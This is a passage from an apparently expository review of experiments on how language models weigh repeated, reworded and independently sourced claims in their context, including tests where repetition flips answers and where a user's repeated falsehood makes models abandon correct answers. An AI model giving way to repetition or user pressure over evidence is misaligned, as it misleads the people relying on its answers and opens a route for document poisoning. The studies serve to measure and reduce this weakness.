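| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 17% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of the second and third reports. Shao and colleagues also cite an older formula for estimates with normally distributed errors, in which k sources with correlation ρ are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, any number of sources is worth at most about 3.3 independent ones.

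Often a reader cannot tell whether documents share an origin. To return to the first example, suppose a document asserts the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and three documents are equally likely to be independent or to be copies of one. All three assert the claim with probability

0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.408

if it is true, and with probability

0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104

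if it is false. The ratio is 3.9, so the probability rises from 10% to only 30%, barely more than after one document. The gain is small because complete agreement is itself a sign of copying. For the claim to become more likely than not, the reader would have to be about 90% sure that the documents were independent before reading them.

Following the most frequent answer is therefore reasonable when there is good reason to think the writers worked separately. It also does little harm when a model knows nothing about the question and must choose between an answer found in four documents and a rival found in one. The more frequent answer has the same support as its rival if the four documents are copies, and is the better choice if they are independent. This argument fails when someone makes copies on purpose, as in the poisoned document collections covered in a later section.

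### Reversing answers to contested questions

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared rewordings with distinct documents using a dataset called GroupQA. GPT-4o wrote yes/no questions on 95 topics, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" For each question, Naphade searched Google for both the affirmative and the negative statement. Two language models judged which answer each document supported, and Naphade kept only the paragraph of each document that was closest to the question. The dataset has 1,635 questions and 15,058 paragraphs, with about 4.6 paragraphs on each side of a typical question. Naphade left out web addresses and publication dates, so a model received only the text.

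The flip tests used a random subset of 200 questions. A model first answered without documents and then received up to ten documents that all opposed its answer. In one condition, these were different paragraphs from the web. In the other, a version of GPT-4o produced them by rewording one paragraph. The table gives the flip rates, along with the flip thresholds for the answers that reversed.

| Model | Flip rate, distinct documents | Flip rate, rewordings | Threshold, distinct documents | Threshold, rewordings |
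|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Rewordings reversed more answers than distinct documents in all four models, which Naphade compares to the illusory truth effect. However, in Llama, the only model whose curves Naphade discusses in detail, distinct documents reversed more answers with one or two documents, and rewordings overtook them as the number grew.

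The thresholds also show that one opposing paragraph, with no repetition, was often enough to cause a reversal. Llama's threshold for distinct documents was 1.27. Every reversal that did not happen at the first document took at least two, so at least 73% of the reversals must have happened at the first, which is at least 46% of all the questions tested. The same calculation gives at least 32% of questions for DeepSeek, 36% for Gemini and 44% for Qwen.

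Kawada and Kellis (2026) offer a possible reason in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They compared the probabilities that models gave to answers before and after an outside source proposed one. A model that followed Bayes' rule would give its earlier log-odds a weight of 1 and add the new evidence. On arithmetic problems, nine models gave their earlier log-odds a weight between 0.20 and 0.65. In the opening example, a weight of w turns odds of 1/9 into (1/9)^w before the document multiplies them by 3. At w = 0.4, the result is odds of about 1.25, or a probability of 55% instead of the correct 25%. Any weight below 0.5 would let one document reverse the answer. Arithmetic problems are very different from contested questions, so this only illustrates how a model can change its answer after one document without counting any evidence twice.

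The thresholds for rewordings are the best evidence in GroupQA that models count the same argument more than once. If extra rewordings had no effect, only the first could reverse an answer, and the threshold would be exactly 1. It was between 1.67 and 2.24, so later rewordings reversed some answers. Some of those reversals may have happened because a later rewording put the argument more clearly, or because the context was longer.

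### How firm the comparison is

The claim that rewordings persuade more than distinct documents is less secure. With 200 questions in each condition, and treating the two conditions as independent samples, Llama's gap of 6.9 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.629 × 0.371/200 + 0.698 × 0.302/200) ≈ 0.047,

so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. It is about 1.4 for Qwen, 2.0 for DeepSeek and 2.6 for Gemini. Only Gemini's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. If both conditions used the same questions, a paired test could be more sensitive, but it would need the number of questions that reversed in one condition and not the other. All four models lean the same way, but they answered questions from the same dataset, so they are not four separate confirmations.

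The sample size is slightly uncertain. With 200 questions, every flip rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 67.6% and 62.9% are not. Some questions may have dropped out, which would make the errors larger, or each rate may be an average over several runs.

Rewordings may also have an advantage because more of them are available. A language model can write ten rewordings of any paragraph, but a typical question had fewer than five distinct paragraphs on the opposing side. If the distinct condition often ran out of paragraphs, the rewordings had more chances to reverse an answer. This could produce the pattern in Llama's curves, where distinct documents are ahead at first and rewordings are ahead later. Comparing the two only on questions with ten opposing paragraphs would remove this advantage.

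The distinct paragraphs are also poor examples of independent evidence. The labelling models rated three quarters of all documents weak, and a label for a whole document may not fit the paragraph taken from it. In Naphade's sample for a question on whether diamond mining helps local economies, one paragraph counted as support for "no" is a citation of a study of mining and rice farming in Liberia. Web pages can also copy one another, and Naphade did not check where their claims came from. A model that gives five such paragraphs no more weight than five rewordings of one may be making only a small mistake.

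In the appendix, Naphade describes rewordings more cautiously, as "often matching or approaching the power of distinct evidence." This summarizes the results more fairly than the main text's claim that models favour redundant evidence. Models that behaved this way would still fail by the standard of the calculation above, in which rewordings should have much less effect than distinct evidence.

GroupQA's questions have no agreed right answers, so a reversal is not an error. A model might first say that nuclear power is renewable, then read a good argument against this and change its answer for the better. GroupQA can therefore show that repetition changes models' answers, but not that it makes them believe false things.

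### Balanced documents, larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Naphade also ran a version in which the model began with one document on each side before the extra documents arrived. Flip rates fell substantially, and rewordings lost influence faster than distinct documents did. This pattern was consistent in Llama, but smaller models sometimes still responded more to rewordings. The models detected a conflict in at least 89.8% of cases. Document order had a small effect, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

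Most retrieved collections contain both sides of a contested question, so this version is closer to ordinary use. In a broader test on about 1,630 questions, not limited to opposing documents, the models reversed only 10% to 22% of their answers. The rates of 63% to 77% apply when everything in the context window supports the same side.

Larger models, according to Naphade, change their beliefs less. The measure is plasticity, the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" after a model reads the documents. Naphade fitted a curve to ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using 100 questions:

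plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097.

Plasticity on the fitted curve falls from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion, a drop of only about 6% each time model size doubles. The fit explains less than half of the variation between models. It does not support Naphade's statement that larger models need exponentially stronger evidence.

Naphade also reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, about a tenth of the 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The curve predicts a value 16 times higher than the reported one for a model of Llama's size, so these figures do not seem to measure the same thing as the curve. They nearly match the change in the average probability of "yes", which went from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek. That average can barely change while individual answers move in opposite directions, and Llama reversed 197 answers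 in the broader test. So the tenfold gap is poor evidence that large models resist persuasion.

The prompt for these probabilities also told the model to base its answer only on the information provided, so low plasticity might mean that a model followed this instruction less closely. The prompt for a plain yes or no did not include that instruction, and the problem probably does not affect the flip tests.

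Step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. But the models received the instruction to reason about the evidence only after they had answered, so the test shows that reasoning rarely revised an answer already given. A model that reasons before it answers might notice that several documents make the same argument, and Naphade's prompt did not test this.

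### Finding an invented fact

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, removed both prior knowledge and disagreement from the test. They used FictionalQA, a set of 1,500 synthetic documents about 100 invented events, written as news stories, blogs, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media posts. They kept questions that GPT-4o could answer from each document alone. Without documents, the tested models answered only 2% to 4% of questions correctly.

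For each of 1,900 questions, a model received one to five documents, which were exact copies of one document, rewordings of that document by another language model, or documents from different genres. A language model then compared each answer with the correct one. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | One document | Five exact copies | Five rewordings | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
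| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Exact copies hardly changed correctness. The smallest model gained 3 to 4 percentage points from two or three copies but not from more, and the 3B model lost 3 points with five. Rewordings helped the smallest model by a similar amount and slightly hurt the 8B model when there were two or three of them. Using different genres raised correctness in every model at every number of documents. Correctness was 12 to 25 percentage points higher with five genres than with five exact copies, and the smallest model gained the most. The headline figure of 17% to 47% is the relative gain.

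Different genres could have helped simply because the fact is worded differently in each new document, and one of them might contain the exact answer string, which a model can copy. Ross and colleagues therefore repeated the test without documents that contained the answer word for word or a near match. To find near matches, they dropped common words such as "the" from the answer and removed any document in which all n remaining words occurred, in any order, within a stretch of 2n − 1 words. For the answer "stabilize soil", this rule excludes a document with the phrase "soil stabilization".

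The researchers gave the remaining 252 questions to the 8B model. It answered 41.7% correctly from one document, 42.9% from five copies, 47.6% from five rewordings and 64.7% from five genres. The advantage of different genres remained, so it does not depend on finding the answer string.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the diversity of the genres and not from better information. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the gain may come from a varied set being likely to include one document that states the fact clearly. The four models answered 70% to 85% of questions correctly from a single encyclopedia entry, but only 37% to 62% from a single social media post. A set of five genres always contains an encyclopedia entry. With that entry alone, the 3B model scored 84.4%, the 8B model 84.6% and Gemma 82.4%, which is close to their scores with all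 five genres and slightly higher in Gemma's case. The comparison is loose because the single-genre figures come from a different selection of questions. Giving the models only the clearest document would test this explanation.

A single rewording gave worse results than the original document in every model, by 2.2 to 5.7 points, so rewording must have lost or blurred some of the relevant detail. Five rewordings did better than one, by 1.0 to 6.8 points, though most of that gain only recovered what the first had lost. The same process could explain why reversing an answer in GroupQA took more documents when they were rewordings, and why the later rewordings had any effect. An experiment can separate this process from double counting by including exact copies, which neither lose nor restore detail, but Naphade did not include them.

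### Why both results can hold

The two studies seem to disagree about whether rewordings matter because they measure different things. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, a wrong answer usually means that the model failed to extract the fact from the text, and seeing the same text again does little to help. The context also contains no competing answer for repetition to outweigh. In GroupQA, the model can produce either answer before it reads the documents, which only shift it from one to the other. Extra copies could add to that shift even if they never help a model understand a text.

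Ross and colleagues also scored only whether an answer was right. Repetition could make a model much more confident in an answer without making the model right more often. Their result therefore does not show that models discount copies, because a model that counted every copy as new evidence could get the same scores.

GroupQA is the more relevant test of whether repetition changes what a model accepts as true, but its data are weaker. The experiment by Ross and colleagues is better controlled but involves no belief that repetition could overturn. An experiment that combined the strengths of both would need documents that disagree about invented facts, with one answer repeated more often than the other. The closest experiments, covered in the next section, attribute conflicting claims to named sources.

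### One extra exact copy, and an instruction to count once

Exact copies have little effect on the answers to ordinary factual questions either. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) took questions from two standard sets that require combining facts from several articles, and retrieved five passages for each question. They then removed, replaced or duplicated one passage, usually one that the model had relied on. On 200 questions from the first set, Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly with or without the duplicate, and 28.5% with the passage removed. On 100 questions from the second set, duplication lowered its score from 54% to 51%. With the duplicate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 67% on 100 questions, a difference well within chance.

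Jain and Vedam also had the models list the passages they had used and state their confidence. Duplication shifted these reports slightly. In one case, a model kept its correct answer about two bands but lowered its confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. Jain and Vedam combined changes in the listed passages, the answer and the confidence into a divergence score, which averaged 0.06 to 0.08 after duplication and 0.53 to 0.64 after removal or replacement. Any variation in the reports makes the score positive, so a small value is weak evidence that duplication had an effect. The reports may also be inaccurate. When Naphade asked Llama which document in a set had the most influence on its answer, it picked the right one on only 26% of 200 questions.

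These questions concern real facts, and Qwen answered 22% of them correctly without any documents, so prior knowledge contributes to the scores. The duplicated passage usually supported the correct answer and nothing contradicted it, so this experiment, like the one by Ross and colleagues, did not test repetition against a competing answer.

Kawada and Kellis found that messages arriving one after another had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. This reduction is closer to correct when the messages are copies, since a copy should add nothing, but it would be an error when they are independent, because their contributions to the log-odds should add in full.

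A system designer might try to prevent double counting by telling the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using the sources and reports described earlier. Each prompt included six reports from two labelled sources, along with how reliable and how closely related the reports were, so every case had an exact correct probability. They measured the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one, with and without the instruction.

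When the three reports from each source were exact copies, the instruction reduced this distance by 0.030 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Counting each set of copies once gives the exact answer here, so Haiku's typical error without the instruction must have been at least 17 percentage points (the square root of 0.030). Haiku probably overcounted the copies, even though the prompt contained everything it needed to avoid doing so.

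The same instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when the reports had independent errors. Both models followed it almost perfectly, and their squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 points. Following the instruction would add the same error to answers that had been exactly right, so both models must have been almost exactly right without it. This does not show that they would discount copies correctly, because counting every report is the right method when the errors are independent. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, followed the instruction closely in only 165 of 744 cases and still improved a little. Whether such an instruction helps depends on how the documents are related and how the model was already weighing them, and prompts in ordinary retrieval don't state how the documents are related.

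### Repetition inside one passage

A claim can also recur within a single text, as when an article makes the same point in its headline, opening and conclusion. This repetition should carry the least weight, since a reader can see that one author wrote it all.

The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). It placed a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" one, two, four or eight times before a question about the capital of Poland. It then measured whether the Pythia models, a family of open models from EleutherAI with up to 12 billion parameters, gave a higher probability to the false or the true capital. With two copies, models of every size preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of 2,000 prompts. Four and eight copies added little. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, like the one Hassan and Barber found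 in people, but here it may flatten only because the figures were already near 100%.

Adding copies also makes the text longer, and length alone can have a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 100 words of unrelated prose about plant cells between a single false statement and the question, the share of false answers from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 29% to 93%, about the same effect as adding a second copy of the claim. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a second copy adds only six words, and inserting true statements about the capitals of other countries lowered the share of false answers. Repeating the claim seems to matter, but the experiment cannot show how much.

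The result may not extend to other models, because Fouilhé and colleagues ran the repetition test only on Pythia. Pythia models are trained only to continue text, so they may copy the repeated city without judging whether the statement is true. The same plant-cell prose reduced the preference for the false capital by up to 28 points in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and up to 39 points in Mistral's Ministral family. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since ending it with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a plain question raised the share of true answers from 0% to 95% in one Qwen3 model.

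In another test, Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 90 words that elaborated on it. The share of answers matching the false claim rose in all 31 models tested, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. One author elaborating on a claim is a realistic form of repetition, but the passage was also longer than the sentence and added invented details, so the effect could come from the length, the details or the repetition.

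No published experiment appears to vary how often a passage states a claim while keeping the passage's length constant. Such an experiment could take a 400-word article that states a claim five times and replace some of the statements with neutral sentences of equal length. The design could follow Koch and Zerback's newspaper interview and test whether language models ever discount a heavily repeated claim, as suspicious readers of that interview did.

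## One source repeated against several sources agreeing

The documents in GroupQA named no sources, so a model had little evidence of whether five paragraphs came from five writers or one. Naming the source of every document provides that evidence.

### Following the majority

Earlier studies found that models tend to give the answer that most of their documents support. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first asked a model a question without documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage for a rival answer, for example that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma. The researchers added Wikipedia passages and more generated text to build sets with up to two passages on each side. The model then chose between its original answer, the rival and "uncertain". The table shows the percentage of cases in which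 three of the eight models kept their original answer, excluding those in which they chose "uncertain".

| Passages for the original answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

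ChatGPT's answers shift toward the side with more passages, but a passage supporting its original answer has more effect than one against it. Starting from one passage on each side, adding a second against the original answer lowered that answer's share by 13 points, while adding a second in favour raised it by 43.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, called this tendency "majority rule". They gave LLaMA2 7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading ones from 2:0 to 0:2. The model's answers tended to match whichever kind was more common. With ten passages, the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduced fell from 62% to 43% when half the passages were misleading.

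Neither experiment can show whether the models were responding to the number of sources or just to the amount of text. The passages supporting each answer were different texts, so each extra passage added both text and an apparent source. ChatGPT also wrote much of the evidence, so several passages could support an answer that it had been told to invent.

### What a source label is worth

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repetition by one source from agreement among several. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters: four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, three of OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI, three of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and three of Google's Gemma-3.

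Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, organisation, building or other entity, identical except for one value. In the researchers' example, both tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner in a fictional country, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Schuster and colleagues created 7,440 such pairs from 373 entities in an existing dataset of fictional news events. The models had no basis for identifying the correct value, and neither value was noticeably more plausible. When the tables had no source labels, the models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time.

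The researchers invented the sources too. They used government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, people with ordinary American names, and social media users with randomly generated usernames. The model had to answer with the letter A or B, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each letter. The effect of the labels is

source preference = P(A | tables with labels) − P(A | same tables without labels).

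If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without source labels, and 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the government source is 15 points. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the sources. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders, because many of the models strongly favoured one position.

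All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or replaced the letters with numbers. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

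Schuster and colleagues don't claim that this order is always right. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. But the order gives a baseline for measuring the effect of repetition, and a more reliable one than asking the models directly would have given. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked which of two sources was more credible, without any tables, reversed a significant preference it had shown in its choices.

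### Two users, or one user twice

The main experiment gave models conflicting answers from a government agency, the source they favoured most, and social media users, the source they favoured least. The users' answer appeared in one or two tables, under one or two usernames. The results table shows how much each arrangement shifted the models' preference compared with one user in one table.

| Arrangement | Tables with the users' answer | Users named | Average shift (points) |
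|---|---|---|---|
| One user, one table | 1 | 1 | 0 (baseline) |
| Two users in the heading of one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| One user, the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two users, one table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

A second copy of the table moved the models' preference about 30 points towards the social media answer, whether the same user or a different one posted it. Adding a second user moved the preference by 6 points when there was one table and by 4 points when there were two. All 13 models favoured the social media answer when the table appeared twice. They still favoured the government's answer when two usernames appeared above a single table.

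A reversal can be correct, because two independent users who agree can together outweigh one government record. But the evidence is the same whether their names appear above one table or two, so no assumption about the users' reliability can justify a shift of 6 points in one case and 34 in the other. When one user's table is shown twice, the correct shift is zero.

The models were also less sensitive to the number of sources than people seem to be. In the New Jersey study by Weaver and colleagues, one person who commented three times raised students' estimates of support by about three fifths as much as three people did. For the models, one user shown twice had 89% of the effect of two users. The comparison is loose because the students were estimating how popular an opinion was.

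Part of the shift could come from position, because the repeated answer appears in two of the three tables in the prompt. A model that always answered from the last table would choose the repeated answer in two thirds of the possible orders. That is a shift of about 17 points from an even split, with no special weight for repetition. Averaging over all orders, as Schuster and colleagues did, does not remove this advantage, which could account for up to about half of the 30 points.

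The heading that names two users is also a weak signal, since it adds only one username, while a second table adds a dozen rows. A longer description of the second user might have had more influence. That possibility weakens the conclusion that the number of sources hardly affects models, but not the finding that one user shown twice can outweigh a government agency.

Schuster and colleagues describe this as a counterpart of the illusory truth effect. The parallel is incomplete because each copy of the table had the user's name above it and the experiment collected no ratings of truth or anything else. The models may simply have chosen the value that occurred more often.

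Repetition can sway models even when the repeated text has no source. When an unsourced table appeared twice against a single table with a source, most models switched to the unsourced table's answer. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so a source label on the opposing table partly counteracts it.

### Telling a model to ignore repetition, and training it to

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved preferences back towards the more credible source. In some models, it also reduced the effect of repetition by one user more than the effect of agreement between two users, as intended. However, only the largest Llama model ranked the sources as it had without repetition.

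A version of the instruction without the warning about repetition worked almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from directing the model to the sources. The instruction may also have been hard to follow, because the model had to reply with a single letter and had no room to list and compare the sources first. The experiment does not show how well the instruction would work for a model that reasons before answering.

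The other remedy was to train Gemma-3-4B to answer as if nothing were repeated. The original model, called the teacher, stayed fixed while the researchers trained a copy, called the student, by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Each training example came in two versions, a plain one with two conflicting tables and a repeated one in which one of the tables appeared again. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was

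loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The part with weight 0.2 keeps the student's answers to plain prompts close to the teacher's, which preserves the original preferences between sources. The part with weight 0.8 penalises the student whenever an extra copy moves its answer away from what the teacher said without the copy. A last stage of 200 steps used only the part that preserves the original preferences.

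The training set had 1,500 examples based on 12 entities and used only newspapers and named people as sources. The researchers tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources. The test prompts also included the instruction to assess credibility, so the published gains measure the combined effect of training and instruction.

The next table converts their results into approximate probabilities that the model gives the government's answer. The conversion assumes that each answer has a 50% chance when the tables are unlabelled, and that the shift remaining after training still favours the repeated table.

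| Table opposing the government's | Original model | After training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No source, shown once | 80% | 72% |
| No source, shown twice | 34% | 62% |
| Social media user, shown once | 53% | 59% |
| Social media user, shown twice | 20% | 52% |

The shift caused by repeating an unsourced table fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, the headline reduction of 79.2%. For a repeated social media table it fell from 33.2 to 7.2, or 78.3%. In both cases the government's answer became more likely again, though barely against the social media user. But the preference for the government over an unsourced table also weakened, from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. The preference for the government over a social media user grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points, perhaps because of the instruction.

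Training of this kind could also make a model ignore real agreement. The examples taught the student to disregard a second copy, and none included a second source that deserved weight. After training, the student treated two users with a table each more like two users in one heading. This is more consistent, but a model that had learned to ignore any table it had already seen would do the same. Testing the student on two independent sources whose agreement should change the answer would show whether it still gives weight to corroboration.

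### How far the result extends

The repeated tables were exact copies, which limits what the design can show about ordinary use, because a retrieval system could delete the duplicates before the model saw them. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that real collections are harder to clean. Rewordings would survive a simple filter, and GroupQA suggests that models give them some weight, but its documents had no source labels. The natural next step is to compare one named user posting the same claim in several wordings with several users posting it once each. A rewording of a factual claim normally keeps the name or date in question, so if models respond to how often a value occurs, most of the effect should remain.

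The models also had to choose one of two answers to a question that the evidence could not settle. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" in a separate test, most models gave it less than half of the probability. Gemma-3-4B gave it under 2%, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% when the tables had no labels and 46% when they did. Most models still ranked the sources in the same order. The researchers tried this option only with two conflicting tables, not with repeated ones. Repetition might affect a model less if it could decline to answer.

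The study used invented entities, so the 30-point shift applies to cases where a model has no prior knowledge to rely on. It did not test step-by-step reasoning, ordinary prose or languages other than English. Thirteen models showed the same effect, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model family, but all of them are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Repetition and position in long texts

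Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested repetition in continuous prose without source labels. They inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words, for example that the capital of the invented country Xaltruvia is Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith. Each statement appeared once, twice or five times. Repeating a statement five times instead of once adds four sentences, which hardly lengthens a text of this size. Length is therefore a much less likely explanation for any effect of repetition than in the experiment with the Pythia models, where the whole prompt was a few sentences long.

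The researchers expressed the effect as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 5 means the odds of the model choosing a statement are five times what they would be if the statement had appeared once.

| Model | Stated twice | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8 | 12.3 |
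| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Repetition raised the odds in every model, but most of the increase came from the first extra copy. If each copy counted as new independent evidence, four extra copies would multiply the odds by the fourth power of what one extra copy does. For Llama-3.1-8B that would be nearly half a million, but the measured figure is 63. The models therefore overcount a repeated statement, but by much less than if they treated every copy as a new source. The effect flattens after the first extra copy, as it does in people. This flattening is less likely to be an artefact than it was for Pythia, because odds have no upper limit.

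These odds ratios apply when the repeated statement comes first and all the statements are grouped at the start of a text on an unrelated subject. When the statements were spread evenly through the text, the odds ratio for five appearances in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63 to about 20. Using a text on the same subject as the question also usually weakened the effect, but strengthened it in Llama-3.3-70B.

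The study's abstract reports a bias towards the most recent statement, but the detailed results do not support a general bias. When the statements came at the start of the text, Qwen2.5-32B's odds of choosing the third statement were about six times its odds of choosing the first, while for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B they were about an eighth. When the statements were spaced out near the end, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing the third were about 14 times its odds of choosing the first. Position can therefore make the same model more or less likely to choose a repeated claim, and researchers who do not vary it may mistake its effect for that of repetition.

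Kurfalı and Östling also let the models write their answers freely. The effect of repetition remained, and 83% of answers named a single capital (or treaty, or genus) without mentioning the others. Only 3% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. In a trial with 50 texts, two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. The researchers then left them out of the full experiment to save money, so they did not measure how repetition affects these two models.

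A newer model did worse in a later study by the same researchers. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) placed two conflicting statements in different news articles, in different wordings and usually in different languages. Each statement appeared once, so the study did not test repetition. With about 1,000 words of text, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave only one of the two conflicting names in each of its 2,400 answers. With about 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13 of 2,400 answers.

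The prompt asked for "only the full name", which discourages any mention of a conflict, and the researchers ran the reasoning models at their lowest level of effort. When they removed that instruction in a smaller set of tests, the models reported more conflicts but still missed the large majority. Östling and Kurfalı contrast this with work in which the best models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when prompted to look for them and allowed to reason step by step.

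## Repeating a falsehood that contradicts what the model knows

A model has no prior knowledge about the capital of Xaltruvia, so it can only rely on the statements in its prompt. Experiments on real facts can test whether repetition overcomes prior knowledge. Researchers ask the model each question without any pressure, keep the questions it answers correctly, and then repeat a false answer to each one several times. In most of these experiments the false answer comes from a user, so the model may be deferring to the user rather than accepting the claim.

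### The same sentence four times

In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and three smaller open models on up to 1,500 easy questions that GPT-4 could answer. Each model faced only the questions it had answered correctly at the start. The user then stated a false answer, for example that Noah was the biblical figure swallowed by a whale, and the model replied freely. After each reply, the researchers repeated the original question as multiple choice, with "don't know" as an option, and left this check out of the conversation history. If the model still answered correctly, the user tried again, up to a total of four attempts.

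In the repetition condition, each of the user's later messages was "I believe" followed by the same false sentence. In the other conditions, each later message gave a new argument, written by GPT-4, that appealed to logic, the speaker's credentials or emotion, and then restated the false sentence. Every condition therefore repeated the claim, so the difference between the repetition condition and the others shows the effect of adding arguments.

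The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, for one set of questions and two kinds of false claim. A denial rejects the right answer ("Ross is not the father of Rachel's baby", about the television series *Friends*), and a rival claim gives a wrong one ("Chandler is the father"). The one-statement rates are calculated from the published four-turn rates and the ratios between the two.

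| Model | False claim | One statement | Plus three repetitions | Plus three logical arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denial | 42% | 64.4% | 66.8% |
| ChatGPT | Rival | 27% | 43.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4 | Denial | 9% | 13.7% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4 | Rival | 2% | 3.6% | 16.4% |

The first statement of the falsehood accounted for between half and two thirds of the effect of all four statements. The three repetitions added 16 to 22 points for ChatGPT but less than 5 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4's rate doubled on rival claims, but it rose only from 1.8% to 3.6%.

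Such a small rise could be due to chance. GPT-4 had answered every question correctly when the researchers selected them, but it got 4.6% wrong at the opening check because they had made its answers slightly more random. The test also stops at the first wrong answer, so the failure rate cannot fall, and a model that occasionally errs has four chances to do so. The experiment had no condition with four neutral messages, which would have measured this effect.

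New arguments affected GPT-4 far more than repetition did. Three logical arguments raised the rate at which it was misled on denials by about 41 percentage points, nine times as much as three repetitions did. On weaker models, the two had nearly the same effect. Repetition alone misled Meta's Llama-2-7B on about 80% of the questions for both kinds of claim, and logical arguments misled it on 86% to 88%. With ChatGPT, emotional appeals were slightly less effective than repetition alone.

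Copying cannot explain the results for denials. A denial names the correct answer and no other, so a model that picked the most frequent name in the conversation would have stayed correct. Yet denials misled GPT-4 almost four times as often as claims that named a wrong answer. The repeated denial may have come to seem true, or the model may have abandoned an answer that the user kept rejecting.

### Familiarity, deference and length

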